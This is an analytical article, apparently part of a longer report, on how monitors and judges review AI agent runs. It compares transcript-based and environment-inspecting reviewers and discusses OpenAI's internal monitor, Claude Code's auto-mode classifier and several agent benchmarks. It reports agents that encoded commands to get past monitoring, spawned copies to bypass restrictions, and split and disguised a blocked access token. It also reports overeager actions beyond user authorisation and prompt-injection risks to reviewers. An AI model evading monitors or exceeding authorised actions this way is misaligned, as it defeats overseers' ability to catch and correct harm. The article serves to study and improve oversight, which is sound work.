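An explanation can sway a judge even if it isn't deceptive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an ordinary explanation. With the explanation, the judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of correct answers, down from 23.3%. On average, the explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong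 ones.

Narration could also make reviewers of agent runs more lenient without making them more accurate. Comparing their recall and false alarms on the same runs, with and without the narration, would show whether it does.

The effect on image questions varied between models. Explanations made GPT-5.6 Luna better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the main test, although they misled it on a separate set of images. Warning the judges to be cautious protected only some of them, and only partly. These questions were about single images, so the effect may differ in size for agent transcripts, where the judge can compare the explanation with a record of actions.

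ScopeJudge doesn't isolate the effect of showing the reviewer the agent's narration. Only its fullest option includes narration, and that option also replaces the summaries of tool outputs with the outputs themselves. With this option, the F1 of both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 rose by less than 0.02, which could be due to either change or to chance.

Whether to include the agent's narration therefore depends on the purpose of the review. It is valuable for judging whether the agent meant to break a rule, but there is a stronger case for leaving it out, as Claude Code's auto mode does, when the reviewer is deciding whether an action is safe to allow. A developer could also ask for a verdict without the narration, then show the narration and let the reviewer change the verdict only where a tool output or user message supports the agent's claim. For example, if the agent wrote that it had confirmed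 all 412 accounts were test accounts, the reviewer would look for the output of that check and find none.

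## Which failures can no reader of the transcript detect?

No reader can detect a failure that leaves the same transcript as a harmless run. A reader can see from the transcript that the agent never checked whether all 412 accounts were test accounts, but can't tell whether they were. Reviewers that can inspect the environment catch some of these failures. In an experiment comparing evidence from the transcript with evidence from the environment, they caught far more harms than a transcript reviewer in two of three test environments. However, the transcript reviewer had seen some of those harms and excused them, and it also caught a few that were not visible in the environment.

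### Evidence that never reaches the transcript

The simplest case is an effect that the tool did not print. For example, "412 rows deleted" leaves out which rows. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in desktop programs, with the example of an agent that exports a presentation as an image. Someone has to look outside the application's window to check that the file exists and contains the right picture. Success can also be hidden, as in another of the paper's examples, where an agent updated a spreadsheet with a command but the open window still displayed the old values. A judge that saw only screenshots failed the run, while a judge that read the file found the new values.

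The missing evidence can also be a fact about the target of an action. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to email a slide deck to a group. The agent sends the right deck to the right group, so the transcript looks like routine internal email. But the group includes an address outside the company, which only its membership list would reveal. The missing fact can also be what the target contained before the action. In one of the paper's browser tests, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The transcript recorded that the agent had written a card, but not that it had replaced one.

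Some effects appear only after the run. In one of Setia and colleagues' tests, a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, had not yet taken effect when the judge inspected the machine. If a transcript shows the agent setting up such a program, a reader can predict the result. But suppose an agent schedules a job that deletes old files from a folder every month, and half a year later someone starts keeping contracts there. Neither the transcript nor the state of the machine at the end of the run could show that loss.

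Judges have trouble detecting side effects. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), several judges read 292 transcripts of web agents. The generative judges (language models that write out their verdicts) had an F1 of 27–34% on unintended side effects. All the judges reached 84–90% on whether the agent had repeated actions unnecessarily, which a reader can see in the transcript. A lack of evidence about side effects in the transcripts could explain this difference, but the test does not isolate that cause. Only 19 of the runs had side effects, and F1 tends to be low when a fault is that rare.

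### A query that finds the twelve customers

To find the twelve live accounts, a reviewer needs the list of accounts from before the deletion and some way to tell customers from test accounts. If it can read last night's backup alongside the live database, it could run this query:

```
SELECT b.id, b.name
FROM backup.accounts AS b
LEFT JOIN live.accounts AS a ON a.id = b.id
WHERE a.id IS NULL
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM backup.orders AS o
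              WHERE o.account_id = b.id);
```

The query lists accounts that are in the backup, are missing from the live database and have at least one order. The last condition narrows the result from all 412 accounts to the twelve, provided that every customer has ordered something and no test account has. If employees also deleted accounts that day, those could appear in the list too, and the reviewer would need the agent's command from the transcript to tell them apart from the agent's deletions.

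The reviewer might not be able to detect the deletion from the live database alone. If the deletion left the customers' orders in place, the reviewer could search for orders that no longer belong to any account. If it also removed the orders, the database would look as if the twelve customers had never existed.

A reviewer with access also has to think of the right check. You and colleagues describe an active judge as a loop:

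aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is what the judge has found so far, and π is how it chooses the next check, aₜ. The check returns a result, oₜ, which u adds to the judge's findings. A judge that finds orders without accounts might then open the backup, while one that only counts the remaining accounts might stop and approve the run.

### The same judge with different evidence

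Setia and colleagues tested how the evidence given to a judge affects its ability to detect harm. They kept the judge's model, definitions of harm and reasoning setting the same. One version read the transcript, including the agent's final message. Another had read-only tools for inspecting the environment but could not see the transcript. A third had both the transcript and the tools.

The runs came from three environments. In the first, agents with command-line access stole files, installed keyloggers or made destructive edits. In the second, agents working in a browser stole passwords and card details or damaged the user's saved data. Both environments are part of DecodingTrust-Arena, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and a separate program checked whether each harm had happened. The third, OS-Harm, has 150 runs of an agent using a desktop computer, which people labelled as safe or unsafe.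 These runs cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection (instructions planted in material the agent reads) and the agent's own misbehaviour.

The table shows how many real harms each judge caught in the runs where both the transcript judge and the environment judge gave a verdict.

| Environment | Real harms | Both caught | Environment judge only | Transcript judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
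| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| All | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

Overall, the transcript judge caught 60% of the harms, the environment judge caught 78%, and at least one of them caught 86%. The environment judge caught more in the browser (95% against 23%) and on the file system (89% against 68%), but the transcript judge caught slightly more on OS-Harm (67% against 64%).

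The environment judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, while the transcript judge flagged 6. Fifteen were flagged by at least one judge, so adding the environment judge to the transcript judge caught six more harms but raised nine more false alarms. Counting both missed harms and false alarms, the transcript judge was right and the environment judge wrong on 17 runs, and the reverse was true on seven. This difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.064).

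The other environments provide little evidence about false alarms. The file-system test had only one harmless run. In the browser, neither judge flagged any of the 53 harmless runs, but the environment judge gave no verdict on 26 of them. If a person had to check every run without a verdict, they would have to check about half of the harmless ones.

OS-Harm is also a weaker test of access to the environment than the other two. The runs were old recordings, so the judge inspected saved screens and copies of the original files instead of a live machine. The agent had seen most of those screens as it worked, so a complete transcript would include them. The labels may also have favoured the transcript judge, because people assigned them by reading the transcripts. If a harm was visible only in the environment, they could have labelled the run harmless, and a judge that found the harm would have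 been marked as raising a false alarm.

The experiment is small for the conclusions it might support. Each environment had a single agent model, many of the file-system runs were variants of the same few tasks, and Setia and colleagues did not rerun the judges to see whether their verdicts were stable. The judges also differed in method as well as evidence, since the transcript judge answered in a single call while the environment judge planned its checks and investigated over many calls. When Setia and colleagues repeated the comparison on half of OS-Harm with GPT-4.1 as the judge model, the two judges again caught different harms. The environment judge caught five that the transcript judge missed, and missed seven that the transcript judge caught.

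### Harms that the transcript judge excused

A transcript reader could have detected some of the 33 harms that only the environment judge caught. In eight file-system runs, for example, the agent stole the same kind of data as in the original task but copied it to a different folder. The transcript judge missed four of these thefts, although it had the agent's commands.

Setia and colleagues had an agent execute the same harmful copying commands in 30 runs, varying only the wording around them. The environment judge caught the theft in all 30 runs, while the transcript judge caught it in 14. The transcript judge did worst when the request claimed full authorisation, though there were too few runs to be sure the wording was the cause. The harmful commands were in all 30 transcripts, so a better reader could have caught the theft every time.

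The judge's explanations also suggest that it often saw the action and accepted it. It missed 31 harms across the file-system and browser tests, and in 27 of these cases it described the action as authorised, requested or routine. The count of 27 comes from a keyword search, so it does not prove that those words decided the verdict.

Missing evidence probably matters more in the browser, because the effect of a click is usually harder to see from the transcript than the effect of a command. In 12 browser runs, the agent damaged the user's saved data, and a reviewer might need the old data to recognise the damage. The transcript judge caught none of these cases, while the environment judge caught 11. The transcript judge caught five of the other ten browser harms.

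*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example of a judge that had the evidence and failed to use it. Gemini 3 Flash received the full conversation, including every tool call, and the source code of the program that grades the runs. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the program found. When it also received the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms.

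The program did better because it reliably compared each tool call with a list of forbidden actions. The paper reports that "trajectory-opaque" evaluation misses 44% of safety violations, but this judge had the whole transcript. The test also could not measure how many harms appear only in the environment, because the program checked tool calls and server logs for violations.

### Harms that only the transcript shows

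A developer who inspected only the environment would miss some harms that transcripts reveal. In Setia and colleagues' experiment, the transcript judge alone caught ten harms. Eight were OS-Harm runs in which the agent complied with a harmful instruction but did not change the environment, and three of those eight were prompt injections.

A failed attempt can also leave the final state unchanged. If the agent had tried to delete the accounts and the database had refused, every account would still be there. The company would want to know that the agent had skipped the dry run and tried to delete them, and the transcript would show both.

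The transcript may also be the only record of the agent's intent, since an empty table looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the request or ignored it.

One of the remaining two catches may be a labelling mistake. The entries at issue, in a file the computer uses to find websites, seem to have been there before the agent started, so the environment judge's verdict that the run was harmless may have been correct.

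In one file-system run, the agent deleted documents, and the environment judge could not tell the deleted files from files that had never existed. The transcript judge did not flag the deletion either, although the transcript contained the delete command. Only the judge that had both the transcript and the environment caught it. That judge also caught the keylogger that had not yet taken effect, which the other two had missed.

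### Reading the agent's account first

The judge with both sources inspected much less than the judge with only the environment. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, it averaged 12.6 tool calls, of which 7.4 gathered evidence. The environment-only judge averaged 24.1, of which 18.5 gathered evidence. Both had the same budget, and the difference was similar when GPT-4.1 was the judge (14.9 calls against 25.7).

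Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge stops looking for evidence once it has an account of what happened. That would be dangerous when the account is wrong. For example, a reviewer that reads that all 412 accounts were test accounts may not open the backup to check. In one browser run involving a payment card, the environment judge found the harm, but the judge that also had the transcript called the run harmless.

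But fewer calls do not necessarily make a review worse, because a judge can use the transcript to decide where to look or to answer a question that would otherwise take several calls. According to the paper's abstract, the judge with both sources missed more harms than the environment judge, but the paper's tables show this only in the browser, where it missed two instead of one. On OS-Harm, it missed 19 harms to the environment judge's 22, and both raised 14 false alarms. On the file system, it missed three instead of five and gave no verdict on one other harm. Reading the transcript roughly halved the number of checks on OS-Harm without a clear loss of accuracy.

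Flagging a run when either of two separate judges objected caught 109 of the 127 harms, while the combined judge caught 102. Five of the seven extra catches were on OS-Harm, where the two judges together raised 15 false alarms and the combined judge raised 14.

A developer can also use separate verdicts to choose which runs to check by hand. The two judges disagreed on 24 of the 147 OS-Harm runs that both judged. If a person had settled those 24, 15% of the remaining verdicts would have been wrong, compared with 20% when every run flagged by either judge counts as harmful. But both judges passed 14 harmful runs, which a person checking only the disagreements would have missed.

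A developer could also have one judge inspect the environment and write down its findings before it receives the transcript. The experiment did not include this arrangement, but it might keep the search thorough and still let the judge notice attempts and deletions.

### AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with tools on a broader set of work, comprising 155 tasks and 516 transcripts. The judges assessed whether the agent had completed its task, not whether it had done harm. For file, database and office tasks, a program repeats the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge can inspect. For search tasks, the judge can browse the web to check the agent's answers.

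Only two models judged the whole benchmark both with and without tools. Tools raised the average F1 of each by about 13 points, from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without tools and the second is with them. The last two columns give the share of failed work that the judge accepted as successful.

| Task | GPT-5 mini F1 | DeepSeek F1 | Failures accepted by GPT-5 mini | Failures accepted by DeepSeek |
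|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 61% → 66% | 64% → 72% | 40% → 18% | 44% → 41% |
| Deep search | 68% → 76% | 63% → 82% | 39% → 37% | 21% → 36% |
| Files | 60% → 68% | 60% → 73% | 42% → 38% | 50% → 49% |
| Databases | 66% → 67% | 66% → 73% | 46% → 35% | 70% → 57% |
| PowerPoint | 45% → 76% | 58% → 83% | 14% → 16% | 11% → 11% |
| Word | 48% → 72% | 70% → 79% | 39% → 28% | 39% → 28% |
| Excel | 64% → 82% | 70% → 80% | 37% → 9% | 33% → 19% |

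GPT-5 mini gained least on databases and most on office tasks, where the result is a document that the transcript may not show. DeepSeek also gained a lot on deep search, which requires several linked research steps.

F1 overstates how much the tools helped the judge catch failures. In this benchmark, F1 measures how well the judge recognises successful work, so it can rise because the judge rejects fewer good runs. This happened when DeepSeek judged file tasks. With tools, it recognised 91% of the successful runs, up from 70%, but it still accepted about half of the failed ones. On deep search, it accepted more failures with tools than without.

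Many of the DeepSeek judge's remaining mistakes came after it had obtained evidence. In its standard mode, misreading tool output accounted for 40–67% of its errors, depending on the kind of task. In other cases, it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one task was to move every file with duplicate content to a new folder, but the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge found those copies and considered the stricter reading of the request, but accepted the agent's reading as defensible.

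Shi, Wang and colleagues tested four more models with tools on three of the seven kinds of task. F1 rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 fell from 70% to 63% on file tasks. The software around the judge also affected F1. When GPT-5 mini ran in a different agent program, its F1 on wide search was 51%, lower than without tools.

A stronger model can make up for some of the missing access to tools. Gemini 3 Pro had an average F1 of 75.1% without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools and only slightly lower than DeepSeek with them. It was not tested with tools, so it is unclear how much a stronger judge would gain from them.

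### Another comparison with the same model

Shi, Wu and colleagues also compared two judges built on the same model, using 321 runs on an Ubuntu desktop. One judge received the task and the first and last screenshots. The other listed the conditions that must hold if the task was complete, then used tools to check each one in the environment.

Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 86.9% with GPT-5.5, from 76.3% to 85.4% with GPT-5.4 and from 78.8% to 85.0% with Qwen3.6, an open-weight model. The first version had only two screenshots, so a judge with the full transcript might have closed part of this gap.

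Access alone did not always help. When the judges could only click through the graphical interface, both GPT models improved, but Qwen3.6 recognised far fewer of the successful runs as successful. Shi, Wu and colleagues suggest that a judge that fails to find evidence may treat this as a sign that the agent failed. Qwen3.6 recovered when it had to list its conditions first and could also read files and settings directly.

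Tools also matter less when the text already contains most of the evidence. You et al. compared five tool-using or multi-step judges on human-preference benchmarks and found uneven gains.

### The costs and risks of access

The extra checks are expensive. In Shi, Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 used about 3,000 tokens per run to judge the screenshots. With tools, it used about 15,000 in a typical run, but a few runs used far more and raised the average to 60,000. On OS-Harm, inspecting the environment cost about $0.04 per run with DeepSeek and $0.51 with GPT-4.1. These costs may be trivial when a company is about to accept an irreversible deletion, but not when it checks every small edit.

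Judges can also get stuck repeating the same call, as the environment judge did in 18 of 75 runs in Setia and colleagues' browser test.

A reviewer may change the environment it is inspecting. Shi, Wu and colleagues ran a checking program after each review to see whether the task was complete. It counted 171 successful runs after reviews by four judges that only looked at screenshots, but between 152 and 164 after reviews by judges that used tools. Some of the difference may come from the desktop behaving differently each time, but the researchers warn that judges that use tools can change the environment. A reviewer of the customer database should therefore work on a copy or have read-only access.

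Reading can also be risky, because files and web pages may contain instructions meant to manipulate an AI system, and a reviewer that opens them is exposed to the same attack as the agent. Setia and colleagues told their judge to treat such text as evidence and never as an instruction. If the reviewer has read-only access, a successful attack could still produce a wrong verdict, but it could not make the reviewer delete more accounts.

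Access to the environment usually means access to private data. To find the twelve customers, the reviewer has to read account names and orders. If the reviewer runs on another company's servers, the customer data has to go there too.

A fixed check can avoid some of these problems, but only for harms that someone has anticipated. The checks that came with the file-system tasks were right on seven of the eight original versions. When Setia and colleagues varied the folder, file name or method, the checks usually missed the harm, and they caught only 8 of the 44 harms overall. The researchers therefore suggest using the environment judge occasionally to find harms the checks miss, then writing fixed checks for them that are inexpensive to run. For instance, after the company discovers the twelve lost customers, it could set the database to block the deletion of any account with an order.

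## How well do separate reviewers do on real agent runs?

Most of the experiments so far used planted faults, short tasks or simulated environments. Companies also run reviewers on agents doing ordinary work, where faults are rarer and nobody knows in advance which runs contain them.

Separate reviewers catch many faults, and in a controlled comparison, one blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But their error rates come from small or selected test sets, and the published figures give almost no evidence of how much a reviewer's separation from the agent contributed to these results.

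### OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic made nearly opposite choices about what a reviewer should read and when. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. The version it described in March 2026 reviews a session after the agent has acted and reads everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's reasoning. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. People review the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

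The monitor found agents that had encoded commands to get past monitoring, called other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. At that point OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as problems nobody had reported. Matching employee reports is a fairly low bar, because employees and the monitor may both miss faults that are hard to spot. The comparison therefore gives no recall figure. The monitor also didn't cover about 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups.

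With this design, the newest model may be reviewing its own work, and if it were scheming, a second copy might not report it. A researcher who works on the monitor agreed that this is a concern, but thought it made sense for now to rely mainly on the most powerful models, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI mostly sees is an excessive focus on completing the task or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, review each session.

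OpenAI changed its monitoring after it began using a model that can work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), when a scanner blocked this model from using an access token, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops and can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue.

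OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but gives no figures. It describes all the misses as low severity, though some people might disagree about one of them, a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine. That command failed only because it timed out. The test was rough because the model did not always misbehave in the same way when replayed.

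### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip this check, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning, explanations or the tool outputs.

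Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It removes the tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier did worse on a set of risky actions when Anthropic included both, though this doesn't show which of the two was responsible. The classifier missed the fewest risky actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

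In the deleted-accounts case, auto mode could stop the deletion, because its classifier would see that the agent hadn't done a dry run. But if the agent had done one, the classifier would not see the list of accounts that the dry run printed. OpenAI's March monitor would see the list, but only after the accounts were deleted.

Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its error rates. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking. If that stage would block, the same model processes the same text again, this time reasoning before it decides.

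| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless calls come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The overeager actions are 52 real cases in which the agent tried to do more than the user had authorised. Anthropic generated the 1,000 attempts at data theft.

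The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so the classifier might do worse on overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the change's history. The classifier misjudged text it had in these cases, so a better classifier could catch them. Its design prevents it from catching others. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

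Anthropic has since given the classifier some evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent chose to look up. The classifier now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine.

### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people who approve each action by hand. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. The dangerous commands never ran.

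Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier. Its published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If their misses had been unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both, close to the actual 110. The testers' misses were therefore nearly unrelated to the classifier's, but the testers would have added only six catches to the classifier's 937 because they caught so few commands themselves.

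Inattention probably explains much of this. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those are probably for safe commands.

The testers in the study were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so the study doesn't measure false alarms. The company was also testing its own product. The result is good evidence that the classifier beats a distracted person, but doesn't show how it compares with a careful one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

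Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out sessions the safety systems failed to flag.

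### How many flags are correct when bad actions are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if nearly all actions are harmless. The share of flags that are correct is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of actions that are bad. Auto mode's published figures give r = 0.83 and f = 0.004. If one action in 1,000 is bad,

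precision = 0.83 × 0.001 / (0.83 × 0.001 + 0.004 × 0.999) ≈ 0.17

so about 17% of flags are correct. In a million actions, the classifier would block 830 of the 1,000 bad ones, along with about 4,000 harmless ones.

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed share of bad actions | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
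| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

The 83% recall comes from the 52 selected overeager actions and the false-alarm rate from ordinary traffic, so the classifier might not catch 83% of the bad actions in that traffic.

If one action in 1,000 is bad, catching every bad action would raise precision only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 29%. The second stage is useful because it reduces false alarms; the first stage alone would have a precision of about 1%. Per million actions, adding the second stage lets through about 100 more bad ones but avoids some 81,000 false alarms.

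Whether 17% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. In auto mode, the agent usually gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms are more of a burden if a person has to investigate them, and at this rate there would be nearly five for every real problem.

False alarms also add up over a long run. If they are spread evenly, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block.

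### A judge built into an ordering agent

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program, rather than customers, generated the test conversations, which emphasized difficult cases such as dietary restrictions and cancellations.

A language model judged each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. An analyst read the full conversations and tool calls to establish the true defects. The main count included only problems that recurred across several conversations, customer languages or kinds of order.

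In one batch, the automated system had caught two of the nine recurring problems the analyst found. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the gate passed every conversation.

The judge may have noticed some of the 23. The gate ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of these notes made a conversation fail. Of the 125, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice because it had no category for such faults.

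The two problems caught in the smaller batch were probably caught by the judge's scores too, since those conversations are numbered as part of the batch of 100 in which the gate flagged nothing.

The notes also don't prove that the judge identified bugs accurately. It flagged possible bugs in 57% of conversations, but when two people independently labelled a sample of 80, one found defects in only 15 and the other in only nine. The people probably missed some, but many of the judge's notes could also have been false alarms. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the notes were correct.

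The system most often missed defects that involved several turns of the conversation. Sometimes an item the customer had not ordered appeared in the cart, or the agent refused to accept a clear confirmation. In another scenario, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after ordering and then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. Defects within one reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, were easier to catch. Most of these defects were visible in the conversation and tool calls, so the system could have caught them without access to the environment.

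### Scores on annotated transcripts

Researchers also test reviewers on recorded runs in which people have labelled the faults. The tasks usually come from benchmarks, but the agents make the mistakes themselves.

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), experts labeled 1,302 runs by four web agents. No language-model judge had a precision above 70% on success, so at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed. Judges sometimes accepted false claims by the agent, such as one that it had applied a search filter. These results are dated, since the judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

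When detecting unintended side effects, GPT-4o had a recall of 92% but a precision of only 8%. The published scores imply that about 72 of the 1,106 test runs had side effects, and that GPT-4o also flagged roughly three-quarters of the runs without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a recall of 35% and flagged about 15% of the runs without side effects. GPT-4o's much higher recall therefore came mostly from flagging more runs, whether or not they had side effects. Paired discrimination is designed to expose this difference.

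In TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, judges must find each error in a transcript and name its type. TRAIL has 148 transcripts with 841 labelled errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the original single-pass judges on research tasks, where it gave the right location and type for 18% of the errors it reported. On software tasks, the figure was 5%.

In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 15% on research tasks and 1% on software tasks when it read each transcript in one pass. It was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recognising which types of error had occurred, but worse at locating them. Nearly a quarter of the software transcripts were too long for it to read.

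When the same model judged each step separately and also checked the run as a whole, it scored 62% and 64%. This is a very large gain from changing how a model reads, but Madvil and colleagues work for the evaluation company Deepchecks and were testing their own system. The measure also covers only the errors a judge reports, not those it misses. Part of the original problem may be difficulty citing the right step, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a correct location on the software tasks but was fairly good at naming the types of error.

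Who and When, also from 2025, tests whether judges can identify the step that caused a failure in runs with several agents. The original judges' best accuracy was 25.5% on one set of runs and 8.8% on the other. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show why such scores can be hard to interpret. In their tests, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

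The rule did so well because most of the agents failed by giving up, and people labeled the failure at the point where the agent stopped. Replaying the run confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those 66 the rule did little better than chance. A judge can therefore get a high score on this task by learning how people label failures.

Naagarajan and Streif also asked Mistral-24B, a fairly small open-weight model, whether customer-service runs had succeeded. It called 99% of them failures, and its confidence in those verdicts did not separate failed from successful runs either (AUROC 0.43). Success depended on the final state of the database, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as a failed one. A stronger model might do better, but they cite similar work by Advani in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65.

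Reviewers also score low on coding agents' runs. In *CodeTracer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had an F1 of 16% at finding the incorrect steps without special tools. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces Traverse, a larger test with 1,423 runs and human-verified labels for the first mistake.

### The case for log analysis

Transcripts are still worth reading despite the low scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's final result can hide both its abilities and the harm it did along the way. For example, an agent may pass a coding test by copying the answer from a later version of the code, or fail only because a tool was broken.

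One test used τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 simulated customer-service tasks. Two language models read the transcripts alongside the official answers and looked for results that had been graded wrongly. People then checked the findings. Half of the tasks had errors or ambiguities. When those tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

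Some of this rise was inevitable because the search began with tasks that the agents almost always failed. More importantly, people confirmed the flaws, which nobody could have found from the scores alone.

One objection to log analysis is that it uses language-model judges, which are themselves unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that an imperfect signal can still be useful. This seems reasonable for narrow questions, but the TRAIL results suggest that it is less true when a judge has to find every error in a long run. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators turn a general question into precise criteria and check the judge's labels against human labels on transcripts they did not use to develop the criteria.

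They also recommend choosing acceptable error rates to suit the purpose. For a rare and serious event, such as a coding agent deleting a database, they would focus on avoiding misses, since people can check the few flags by hand. A precision of 17% might then be acceptable. But the number of flags also matters, and auto mode's error rates would produce about 4,800 flags per million actions.

### Why field results rarely isolate independence

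To measure how much a reviewer's independence helps, a developer would need verdicts on the same runs from the agent in its original conversation, a fresh session of the same model, and a different model. All three would need to be given the same text and question. Few reports on deployed systems include any self-review, let alone all three kinds of verdict.

Anthropic's classifier works in a new context, has different instructions from the agent, reads less of the transcript and may run on another Claude model. Its 83% recall is the combined result of these differences, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. OpenAI uses several monitors, and it could help separate these effects by publishing which faults each monitor caught and which sessions came from the same model as the monitor.

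AgentRewardBench allows a limited test of whether a judge favours its own runs, because GPT-4o was both an agent and a judge. As a judge, GPT-4o overestimated its own success rate by 4.0 percentage points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 5.0, Qwen2.5-VL's by 9.4 and Llama 3.3's by 0.5. These figures show no sign that it favoured its own runs. But they are net figures, in which a wrongly rejected success cancels out a wrongly accepted failure, and some agents' mistakes may have been easier to spot than others'. GPT-4o also judged its runs outside the conversations where it had acted, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have been more lenient within them.
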